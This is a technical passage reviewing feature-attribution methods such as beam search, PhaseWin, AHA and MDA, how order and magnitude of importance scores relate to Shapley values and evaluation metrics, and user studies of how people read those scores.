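| B, C | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The search first tries each word in first place and keeps the best few partial rankings, called beams. With two beams, it keeps A (0.05) and B (−0.15). It then extends both by one word, which gives 0.70 for A then B, 0.20 for A then C, 0.50 for B then A and −0.20 for B then C. It keeps the best two again, adds the last word to each and returns the ranking A, B, C. Dividing 0.70 by 4 gives 0.175, the difference between the comprehensiveness of 0.4125 and the sufficiency of 0.2375.

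Each word's score is its rank, which gives 3, 2 and 1. The final shift, which matches the signs to those of the occlusion scores, changes nothing here because all three are positive. The words "innovative", "truly" and "cursory" contribute 0.40, 0.10 and −0.30. Their ranks are also 3, 2 and 1, and subtracting 1.5 gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These scores have the right signs, but those of "truly" and "cursory" are the same size, although the effect of "truly" is a third as large.

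Zhou and Shah tested the search on film reviews with RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify them:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 100 beams | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| Beam search, 1 beam | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 4.75 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | – |
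| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | – |

Even a single beam beats LIME in less than a tenth of the time. More than about ten beams add little, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search gets close to the best order. Zhou and Shah ruled out checking every order of a 19-word sentence, but an exact search needs the model's output for only 524,288 sets of words, because each term depends on which words are at the top and not on their order. That is about 17 times the maximum number of model runs for 100 beams, so an exact check on a sample of reviews would be feasible.

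### Does the search exploit the model?

A search over many damaged texts may rank a word too highly because removing it happens to disrupt the model's prediction in one unusual fragment. LIME and SHAP are less prone to this error because they average a word's effect over many fragments. Zhou and Shah tested for it by adding random noise to the ranks, since a little shuffling should sharply worsen the score of an order that depends on such fragments.

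At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 4 ranks, neighbouring words swap about 43% of the time. The search's explanations lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but still had the best score. They also did fairly well on tests that the search did not optimise for. Removing words in the search's order changed the predicted class after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 36.1% for SHAP. On deletion rank correlation, the search scored 0.438, between SHAP (0.369) and LIME (0.527).

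However, all these tests delete words from the input to the same model. If the model reacts strangely to broken sentences, an order that exploits this will do well despite the noise, and on related metrics too. Hase and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they retrained models on a mixture of whole texts and texts with most of the words masked, so that masked texts were no longer unfamiliar. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the comprehensiveness that random search could reach on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make these metrics easier to optimise, because more of the words a search might remove will push the model's confidence to an extreme.

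Tests with a known answer avoid part of this difficulty. When Zhou and Shah randomised the labels and inserted a telltale sentence into favourable reviews only, 92% of the inserted words were among the search's top-ranked words, compared with 84% for LIME. When they inserted a telltale sentence into reviews of both classes, the figures were 67% for the search and 72% for LIME. Deleting the sentence then does not turn a review into a typical member of the other class, so the metric the search optimises is less helpful. The search is competitive at finding real evidence, but its lead is smaller and less consistent than on its own metric.

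### Faster searches and learned rankings

With one beam, the method is a greedy search that rescores every remaining feature before each choice. For 100 image regions, testing each candidate by both insertion and deletion takes 10,100 model runs. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by working in phases. In each phase, the algorithm scores all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. It drops regions with far smaller gains, puts those with nearly as large a gain into a pool, and leaves the rest for the next phase. It then rescores only a small window of the pool until the gains become too small.

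On photographs classified by CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision-language model, PhaseWin used 872 model runs and had an insertion score of 0.799, while greedy search used 1,736 runs and scored 0.824. For object detection with 50 regions, PhaseWin used 537 runs and scored 0.479, while greedy search used 2,549 and scored 0.520.

Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, a version of faithfulness correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the plain gradient did slightly better (0.188) than greedy search (0.174) or PhaseWin (0.172), although its insertion score was only 0.440. On another CLIP model, greedy search was slightly ahead of the gradient. The search methods' large lead in ordering the regions did not carry over to μ-fidelity.

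*Learn to Rank* introduces Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), which moves the search into training. A neural network looks at an image and produces a heatmap directly. To train it, the researchers need to know how small changes in the heatmap affect deletion and insertion, but ordinary sorting gives no such information, because the order stays fixed until two scores cross. AHA therefore uses a soft sort. It compares each region's score aᵢ with evenly spaced targets pⱼ, which run from 1 down to 1/N for N regions, using

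Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

It adds random noise, divides by a temperature τ, takes exponentials, and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. Each region then belongs partly to every rank. Adding up a region's memberships in the first k ranks gives its value in a soft mask, which partly removes or restores regions, and the network learns from the classifier's response.

The evenly spaced targets don't pull the scores towards even spacing. Expanding the square gives −aᵢ² + 2aᵢpⱼ − pⱼ², and the rescaling cancels every term that depends only on the region or only on the rank, leaving 2aᵢpⱼ. Adding a constant to all the scores therefore has no effect on the soft sort, while stretching them makes the masks sharper. Training pushes scores apart wherever a clean separation improves deletion or insertion, and a separate penalty discourages isolated peaks. The values affect training,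 as noted in the paper, but nothing in the objective makes a score of 0.4 mean twice as much output as a score of 0.2.

Training AHA takes about four and a half hours on four graphics processors for each classifier, after which it produces a heatmap in 0.016 seconds. A user can also run a few more training steps on a single image. In one demonstration, the researchers retrained a classifier on photographs of sunglasses that all contained a small white circle. AHA had not been trained on the altered classifier, and its first heatmap highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. Over five extra steps, the heatmap shifted to the circle.

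### Where magnitudes can enter

The search objective can include a term that depends on the size of the scores, because Zhou and Shah's definition of an additive metric lets each term use the scores of the top features as well as their order. But beam search has to evaluate unfinished explanations. MAS compares shares of the total score with shares of the output, and the total is unknown until every feature has a score. Fixing the total in advance, for instance at the full output of 0.75, solves this, but the search must then try several values for each feature as well as several positions.

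Infidelity is harder to include because it tests arbitrary sets of removed features and needs all the scores at once. Simulated annealing, which randomly changes a complete explanation and sometimes accepts a worse one, could handle infidelity, but each change would need a full evaluation. The developer would also have to choose how much weight to give infidelity.

**Gradient descent on the values** works for a smooth metric such as infidelity, though it isn't needed there because the best scores can be solved for directly. It fails for comprehensiveness because a slight change in a score doesn't change the metric. The developer can fix this by replacing the sorting step with a soft version, as in AHA.

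Once a search has ranked the features, any rule that keeps their order can be used to assign scores. Assigning the scores can also reveal a conflict between the order and the numbers. When all removal sets are equally likely, the scores with the lowest infidelity for A, B and C are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.00. If a search had put B first and we required B to score at least as much as A, the best scores would be 0.30, 0.30 and 0.00. The tie shows that infidelity would be lower with A scored above B.

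### Metric-Driven Attributions

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025) developed the most complete version of this last approach in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*. Their method, MDA, explains classifiers that process an image as a grid of patches, typically 196 or 49.

The method finds the order in two stages. Starting from a blurred image, it repeatedly restores the patch that raises the output most, until the output reaches 90% of its value for the full image. These patches rank highest. To order the rest, it starts from a black image and repeatedly adds the patch that leaves the output lowest, so the least important patches are added first. It works backwards because removing one patch of an object may have no visible effect while the rest of the object remains.

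MDA then uses the order to calculate an insertion curve and a deletion curve. Since one list of scores can't match both curves in MAS, MDA averages them. The deletion column below shows the share of the output lost.

| Words restored or removed | Insertion | Deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| A, B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each word's score is the rise in the average when we reach that word, which gives 0.53, 0.40 and 0.07. Multiplying these shares by the full output of 0.75 gives the Shapley values of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05.

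In this example the rises get smaller at each step, so the scores agree with the order. In general a later patch may bring a larger rise than an earlier one. MDA therefore looks for a new curve D that stays as close as possible to the average curve M:

minimise 1/(N + 1) × Σ (Dᵢ − Mᵢ)²

The new curve must run from 0 to 1, and no step may be larger than the one before it. Finding this curve is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that software can solve reliably.

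The constraint matters if we fit the three-word deletion curve alone. The curve rises by 0.27 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.07 for C, so B's rise is larger than A's. The quadratic programme returns 0.427, 0.427 and 0.147, so A and B tie, and C's share more than doubles even though its effect has not changed.

This solution does not minimise the MAS penalty either, because MAS uses absolute gaps and the programme uses squared ones. Its average gap from the deletion curve is 0.080, compared with 0.067 for the scores that do best under MAS deletion (0.35, 0.35 and 0.05). The programme produces the Shapley values here because it weights the two curves equally and squares the errors, whereas the combined MAS measure barely constrains the split between A and B.

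### Why the average gives Shapley values

Deleting features in a given order undoes adding them in the reverse order. When we delete A first, we lose 0.20, which is what A adds when we add it last. Averaging the insertion and deletion curves therefore averages each feature's marginal contribution in one order and in its reverse.

Suppose the output contains only individual effects wᵢ and interactions wᵢⱼ between pairs of features. In any order, feature i's marginal contribution is wᵢ plus its interactions with the features already present. In the reverse order, it is wᵢ plus its interactions with all the others. The average is

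wᵢ + ½ Σ wᵢⱼ, for all j other than i

which is the Shapley value. For A, this is 0.60 − ½ × 0.40 = 0.40. Any other order gives the same result, so one order and its reverse replace an average over all six. Statisticians know the general technique of pairing a sample with its opposite as antithetic sampling, and in the estimation of Shapley values it is also called paired sampling.

The same argument gives the ranking. PhaseWin's search objective for a set S is v(S) + v(U) − v(U without S), where U is the set of all features. This is twice the averaged curve before rescaling, and it differs only by a constant from the terms in Zhou and Shah's search. When features interact only in pairs, the objective is twice the sum of the Shapley values of the features in S. The best order under comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is then the order of the Shapley values, so the quadratic programme makes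 no corrections.

Gu and colleagues derive a condition that supports this result, though they use it to make a different point. Greedy search has a performance guarantee for objectives with diminishing returns, and earlier work had used that guarantee to justify greedy attribution. They prove that the two-sided objective can have diminishing returns everywhere only if it is a sum of fixed amounts, one for each region. This requires each pair's interaction to be the same when the pair is added to a set of other regions as when it is added to all the regions outside that set. They call this condition extremely restrictive, but every model with only pairwise interactions meets it.

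The link to Shapley values no longer holds when three features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when three words are all present. Adding the words in order gives the whole gain to the third word, and adding them in reverse gives it to the first, so the averaged scores are ½, 0 and ½ instead of the Shapley values of ⅓ each. The quadratic programme then changes the scores to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which still gives the first word more than the others even though all three are interchangeable.

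MDA also breaks the link to Shapley values by using two baselines, a blurred image for insertion and a black one for deletion. The two curves then describe different value functions, and the interactions no longer add up to the Shapley value of either. Walker and colleagues do not mention this link, and when they compare MDA with SHAP, they wrongly describe SHAP as evaluating every order and choosing the best-scoring one.

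### Breaking ties

The programme allows equal steps, but MDA needs every patch to have a different score so that the insertion and deletion tests follow the order it found. MDA therefore multiplies the step for the patch in position i by 2 − i/N. Walker and colleagues state that this does not increase the MAS penalty much when there are many patches.

The factor starts near 2 for the top patch and falls to 1 for the last, however many patches there are. When a few patches account for most of the output, the factor is nearly the same for all the patches that matter, so the gap between the old and new curves is small. For a smooth exponential curve that reaches 90% of the output after a quarter of the patches, the average gap is about 0.006. If all the steps are equal, it approaches 1/18, or 0.056, as N grows. MDA usually produces sparse maps of the first kind, so the claim that the gap is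 small is reasonable in practice, but the number of patches is not the reason.

The factor has other side effects. Patches whose steps are zero stay tied, because multiplying zero by the factor still gives zero. Where the programme forces a tie because the order and the curve conflict, the factor hides the conflict by making the earlier patch look more important. The scores also no longer add up to the output. Adding a tiny amount that decreases with rank would separate all the patches and leave the sizes almost unchanged.

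The table compares ways of assigning numbers to the order A, B, C, with MDA's shares converted to amounts of output before tie-breaking.

| Rule | A | B | C | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the ranking | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Insertion curve | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Deletion curve, no step larger than the last | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Average of the two curves | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
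| The same average after tie-breaking | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.67 |
| Lowest infidelity, all removal sets equally likely | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.4 |

### Sparse and dense maps

MDA lets the user choose between a sparse map, which uses the fitted scores, and a dense one, which is meant to show every relevant feature. In the dense map, each patch with a fitted score of at least 0.005 gets (N − i)/N instead, so its magnitude again depends only on its rank i. In images with 196 patches, about 60 patches get these new scores, which run from 0.99 down to about 0.69. The rest stay below 0.005. A setting γ blends the two maps, from 0 for sparse to 1 for dense.

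The dense map should keep the order of the patches, but it changes the results of rank-only tests. In a test on 100 images, the insertion score fell from 0.864 to 0.812 and the deletion score worsened from 0.259 to 0.350. This is probably because the software blends neighbouring values when it enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so the sizes of the patch scores affect the order of the pixels. A metric that uses only the order of pixels can therefore still depend on the sizes of the patch scores.

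### Results and the claim to be first

Walker and colleagues compared MDA with seven other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results for the classifier with 196 patches. It includes TIS, which removes groups of patches inside the transformer, and Bi-Attn, which combines attention with gradients.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | MAS insertion | MAS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
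| MDA | 0.856 | 0.232 | 0.775 | 0.279 |
| TIS | 0.761 | 0.196 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Bi-Attn | 0.760 | 0.218 | 0.649 | 0.320 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.737 | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.312 |

MDA ranked first in every test except ordinary deletion, where it tied for fifth of eight. It did worse there because its insertion stage fixes the top of the ranking before the deletion stage has any influence. On 100 images, a version that used only the deletion stage improved the deletion score from 0.259 to 0.151 but worsened the insertion score from 0.864 to 0.710.

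MDA is slow, taking 13.3 seconds per image compared with 1.1 seconds for TIS and much less for most of the other methods. With 49 patches, MDA takes 1.1 seconds. These times are for a version that already uses a Bi-Attn heatmap to narrow the search to 28 candidate patches at each step, which reduces the number of altered images from more than 19,000 to about 5,500.

The paper describes MDA as the first attribution algorithm driven directly by the metrics used to assess it, which is wrong as a general claim. Yeh and colleagues calculated the scores with the lowest infidelity in 2019, and Hase and colleagues searched for masks that optimise sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2021. Zhou and Shah had also asked almost the same opening question as the MDA paper and answered it with beam search. MDA adds a separate step that fits magnitudes to a metric and is meant to preserve an order found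 by search.

### Order and magnitude in one score

For the same photographs, *Learn to Rank* reports a difference of 0.471 between AHA's MAS insertion and MAS deletion scores, close to MDA's 0.497 and well ahead of TIS's 0.230. The paper presents this as evidence that AHA is faithful beyond the rank-based metrics it was trained on.

Separating the order of the scores from their magnitudes changes the conclusion. Walker and colleagues calculate the output curves the same way for the ordinary tests and for MAS, so subtracting the MAS difference from the ordinary difference gives the total penalty for badly sized scores.

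| Method | Insertion minus deletion | The same with MAS | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.127 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.496 | 0.311 | 0.185 |
| Bi-Attn | 0.542 | 0.329 | 0.213 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.245 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.335 |

AHA's penalty is almost twice MDA's and higher than Grad-CAM's. AHA still does well on MAS because its order is so much better that it outweighs the poorly aligned magnitudes.

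The total penalty can't be smaller than the average gap between the insertion and deletion curves, since no single list of scores can match both. Based on the published averages, this gap is at least 0.088 for MDA, so its scores are already fairly close to the best possible for its ranking. For AHA, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.009. Applying MDA's fitting step to AHA's ranking would therefore probably beat both methods on MAS.

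### When one metric sets and judges the numbers

MDA's low penalty shows that the optimisation worked, but it is not independent evidence that the numbers are right, because they were set to reduce that penalty. Zhou and Shah point out that a metric can also be built from an explanation method. For any method d, the metric could be the negative distance between a given explanation and the one that d produces, which guarantees d a perfect result. Someone who prefers the scores 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 can choose MAS insertion as the metric, and someone who prefers 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 can choose infidelity with single deletions.

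Metrics for explanations use only the input, the explanation and the model. An optimiser has access to all three, so it can search for an explanation that scores well before the evaluation takes place. A classifier can't do the same on its own test, because it never sees the correct labels of the test images.

Walker and colleagues' other tests provide little evidence about magnitudes. Two remove the highest- or lowest-ranked pixels and record the classifier's accuracy, and a third uses a rank correlation. A comparison with the outlines of objects does depend on the sizes of the scores, because it applies a threshold to the map. But the researchers chose the value of γ that gave MDA the best results, and a classifier may rely on the background anyway.

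*Learn to Rank* tested MDA more independently, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaging the results over black, grey and blurred baselines. Insertion minus deletion was 0.456 for MDA and 0.496 for TIS, the reverse of their order in MDA's own evaluation. The two evaluations also used different images, so the baselines may not explain the whole change, but part of MDA's original lead probably came from testing it with the baselines it had optimised for.

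Another test in the same paper multiplies each pixel by its normalised score and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. Confidence fell by 48.7% on average with MDA, compared with 11.2% for TIS and 15.9% for AHA, and only Grad-CAM did worse than MDA. This test uses magnitudes, and MDA had not optimised for it. However, the test favours maps with high scores everywhere, since a score of 1 for every pixel leaves the image intact, while MDA's sparse maps black out most of it. The result gives reason to distrust both this test and MAS as general measures of magnitude, and shows that a method that leads on MAS may not lead when the same scores are used differently.

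A developer could reduce the circularity by fitting the scores to some sets of removed features and checking how well they predict the effect of removing others, as models are fitted to training data and checked on test data. MDA's averaged curve uses only the top-ranked words and their complements. For the order A, B, C, this leaves out B alone and A with C. The fitted scores predict losses of 0.30 and 0.45 for these removals, but the actual losses are 0.10 and 0.25. With 196 patches, an optimiser couldn't test every possible set in advance, so removing randomly chosen sets would be a real test, at least for the baseline and mix of set sizes the developer had picked.

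## Whether people use the numbers or only the order

The magnitudes of importance scores are useful only if someone reads them, even if the scores predict a model's behaviour well. A ranking found by search is enough for a reader who only wants to know which feature came first.

### What the order can't answer

| Question | Is the order enough? | In the three-word example |
|---|---|---|
| Which word should I check first? | yes | A |
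| Does one word dominate? | no | A's score is between 1.2 and 6 times B's |
| How much will the output fall if I delete A? | no | by 0.20, but the four lists give 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Does A matter more in this text than in another? | no | A could rank first in both, with 0.40 in one and 0.04 in the other |

People can also need the sizes of the scores to predict which way a model leans. Suppose one feature supports a prediction by 0.40 and two others oppose it by 0.30 and 0.05. The total is 0.05 in favour. If the last feature opposes it by 0.20 instead, the total is 0.10 against, although the signs and the order are the same.

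Patel distinguishes readers who use an explanation as a shortlist of features from those who use the amounts, for instance to justify a decision to the person affected. In 45% to 94% of the cases in the experiment with age bands, the predicted class stayed the same but SHAP's score for age changed more than it did in 95% of reruns of SHAP. Readers who use the amounts would have received a different account of the same decision. Patel considers this use of the amounts the reason for having such explanations at all, but the experiment had no human participants, so it can't show how common this use is.

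### What data scientists count as disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what it means for two explanations of the same prediction to disagree. The data scientists worked at US technology and financial companies and regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP.

| What participants compared | Number out of 25 |
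|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 21 |
| Whether the top features count for or against the prediction | 19 |
| The order of the top features | 18 |
| The relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score | 16 |

Participants mentioned magnitudes mainly as something to leave out. All but one said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. Participants typically looked at the top five to ten features, which is consistent with Zhou and Shah's remark that many toolkits show only the top few by default.

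Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four compare the top k features by membership, position, sign, or both position and sign. The other two take features the user selects and compare their order. None uses the size of a score except to rank the features. For A, B and C, occlusion, the Shapley values and the list that makes A six times as important as B agree perfectly on every measure.

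When people compare methods whose scores are in different units, they have good reason to ignore the values, but that reason doesn't apply when they use only one method. Someone who would never compare a LIME coefficient with a SHAP score may still care whether the SHAP score for salary is twice the one for credit history. We can't tell from the study how many people do.

### Whether experts know what the scores mean

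*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use the SHAP software package and generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so each feature's contribution can be read directly from the model. The researchers first watched 11 people explore a model of income in which they had planted six kinds of problem. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six kinds on average, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

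Participants had particular trouble with the sizes of the scores. SHAP's force plot shows the contributions as sections of a single bar, and one participant asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" The same person noticed that axis ranges differed between charts, but many others missed this and misjudged the contributions. Another participant did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that the tool had a good reason to use log-odds, a choice that affects the ratios between scores.

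The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, gave them a tutorial, and asked what the axes of the charts represented. For explanations of single predictions, these were the answers about the score axis:

| Description of the score axis | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
| Did not understand | 54.6% |

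Many of the people who did not understand the scores thought they were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. The figures combine both tools. Someone who can't define a score can still see that one bar is twice as long as another, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate a general grasp of the charts from an understanding of the scores. But a person who mistakes a contribution for a prediction can't use its size correctly.

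About half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other participants did and rated the model about as ready to deploy. The rearrangement changed the ranking but kept the numbers, so this comparison can't show what the numbers add to the ranking. The results suggest that many readers don't examine even the ranking critically.

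### How readers judge the importance of a word

The best evidence that people respond to magnitudes comes from *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences each, with every word shaded in red according to its score. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so the same shade could rank first in one sentence and last in another, which let the researchers estimate the effects of score and rank separately.

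The score had by far the largest effect on ratings, which rose with the depth of colour over almost the whole scale, even after accounting for rank. Rank also had its own effect, so a word of the same shade seemed less important when other words in the sentence were darker. One participant gave a word a 3 because it seemed to have the third-darkest of four shades.

Properties of the text unrelated to the scores also influenced the ratings. People rated longer words as more important, up to about eight characters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. They rated words in longer sentences as less important, and strongly positive or negative words as more important. Ratings also drifted upwards over the session.

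Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 English speakers and real integrated gradients scores. Score and word length mattered in all three studies, but rank mattered only in the two English ones. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effect of word length again with SHAP scores and Wikipedia text.

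Bar charts removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank. They also led to lower ratings overall for the same scores, so a rating of 5 can mean different things on different displays. These studies show that people take in more than the order of the scores, but not that anyone reads a score of 0.4 as twice 0.2 or makes better decisions because of it.

### Adding up the bars

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested whether scores help people predict a model's output. Participants saw five attributes of a wine, a person or a patch of forest and had to say which of two labels the model would choose. Some also saw signed scores, some saw scores with the negative ones set to zero, and some saw no scores.

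The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud. With signed scores, all of them weighed the bars for one label against the bars for the other. They often looked only at the largest bars and considered the smaller ones when the result was close. One student just counted the bars on each side, which requires no magnitudes. Without the negative scores, some students added up the scores after guessing each one's direction, some looked for past cases with similar values for the top features, and a few looked for patterns in the scores alone.

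In their main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred the strategies of 335 online participants by fitting models of each strategy to each person's answers. When people saw only the non-negative scores, 37% to 39% appeared to add them up, and this group predicted the model best. Another 18% to 37% relied on the top features, and 22% to 35% ignored the scores. Signed scores led to significantly better predictions than no scores, but only marginally better ones than non-negative scores.

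This is the clearest sign that people can use amounts. It also makes completeness useful in practice, because adding up the bars works only if their sum reflects the output. But the comparison between groups doesn't isolate magnitude. Setting negative scores to zero removes their direction as well as their size, and no group saw the features ranked and signed but without numbers. The strategies are also inferred. People may have chosen the strategy that suited their ability, so adding up may not have caused the better predictions.

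### How the display changes the amounts

Software uses a rule to convert each score into the colour or bar length that a reader sees. Suppose one text has the Shapley values 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, and a second text has scores a tenth as large. The table shows the colour strength, from 0 to 1, under four common kinds of rule.

| Display rule | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for both, from 0 to 0.40 | 1, 0.75, 0.13 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.01 |
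| One scale for both, clipped at 0.30 | 1, 1, 0.17 | 0.13, 0.10, 0.02 |
| Each text divided by its own top score | 1, 0.75, 0.13 | 1, 0.75, 0.13 |
| Mask: show scores above half the top score | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Clipping gives every score above a limit the same colour, so A and B appear equal in the first text. Dividing by the top score makes the two texts look identical, and the same happens when software normalises each image separately. In the first study by Schuff and colleagues, one participant saw the one-word review "best" in a light shade and rated it 2. Normalising that review on its own would have turned the word fully red.

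Research on ordinary charts suggests that the choice of axis limits influences how large people judge the values to be. *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) describes experiments by Bradley and colleagues, who plotted the same values with different axis limits. People judged the values to be larger when the points were near the top of the chart. The effect reversed when the researchers inverted the axis, so the judgements depended on the points' position relative to the ends of the axis. If this applies to importance scores, a chart that always stretches the top feature's bar to full length will make that feature look important even when its effect is tiny.

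Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, came closest to comparing explanations with and without magnitudes. They divided 90 people into three groups, which saw heatmaps as masks, as contour lines at five levels or in continuous colour. In each trial, participants saw nine versions of one heatmap with different display settings and selected those that captured the object in the photograph. As the heatmap's overlap with the object increased, the number of versions people accepted rose almost twice as fast with contours or continuous colour as with masks. People apparently used the extra information to discount weakly highlighted areas. Contours and continuous colour did not differ significantly, so five levels may be enough for this task.

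A mask also removes the order of the highlighted pixels, so the benefit may come from the order instead of the magnitudes. The task was also about the object in the photograph, not the model. But the study did find that when a heatmap spread beyond the object, people preferred versions clipped at a higher minimum, which hid the weaker scores. A designer could therefore make a heatmap look better focused without changing the explanation.

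### Comparing one prediction with another

In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) agree with earlier work that scores are hard to interpret in isolation, and argue that contrasting them with other predictions makes them more useful. Their method explains models that rank items, such as job candidates. It hides features for all the candidates at once, measures how similar the new order is to the original, and divides that similarity among the features using Shapley values.

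A simulated hiring model with known biases favours one university, whose graduates can rank highly without meeting the job requirements, and reduces the scores of graduates from another by 30%. For an ordinary list of candidates, meeting the requirements was the most important feature. When the list included an unqualified graduate of the favoured university, the score for requirements fell and the score for university rose, a change that neither explanation would have shown alone.

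The score for university also rose when candidates came from universities with different grading scales, because the model needs to know the university to interpret a grade. So a change in a score can show which decision to investigate but not whether the model is biased. Heuss and colleagues also argue that selecting the top two features would hide the bias, because a biased and an unbiased model would probably share the same two. This is an argument against unordered selections but not against rankings, which would also show that the biased model in their example relies more on university than on requirements. Magnitudes are needed to detect a change in a feature's influence when its rank stays the same, and the scores being compared must then have the same unit and baseline.

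### An experiment with a fixed ranking

None of these studies kept the ranking fixed and changed only the numbers, and no published experiment that does so is easy to find. One could use short texts like the three-word example. After a lesson on what the scores mean, every participant would see the words in the order A, B, C and learn the model's output for the full text. Different groups would see different numbers:

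| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | – | – | – |
| Occlusion scores | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Evenly spaced, same total | 0.175 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Gains in the order A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Participants would name the most important word and then estimate how far the output would fall if they deleted A. All the groups should do equally well on the first question. On the second, people who use the numbers would answer about 0.20 if shown the occlusion scores and about 0.60 if shown the gains, while people who use only the order would give similar answers in every group. The correct answer is 0.20, so the experiment would also show whether wrong numbers lead to worse estimates than no numbers.

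A second task could show two texts with the same ranking and ask which text's output would fall more without its top word. Half of the participants would see both texts on one scale, and the other half would see each text normalised separately. Another group could see error bars, to test whether people disregard gaps smaller than the estimation error. The occlusion scores and the evenly spaced ones are similar for this text, so the experiment would need many texts in which they differ more. If people still did no better with the occlusion scores than with the evenly spaced ones, a search method that returns only ranks would be almost as useful to these readers as one that returns scores.
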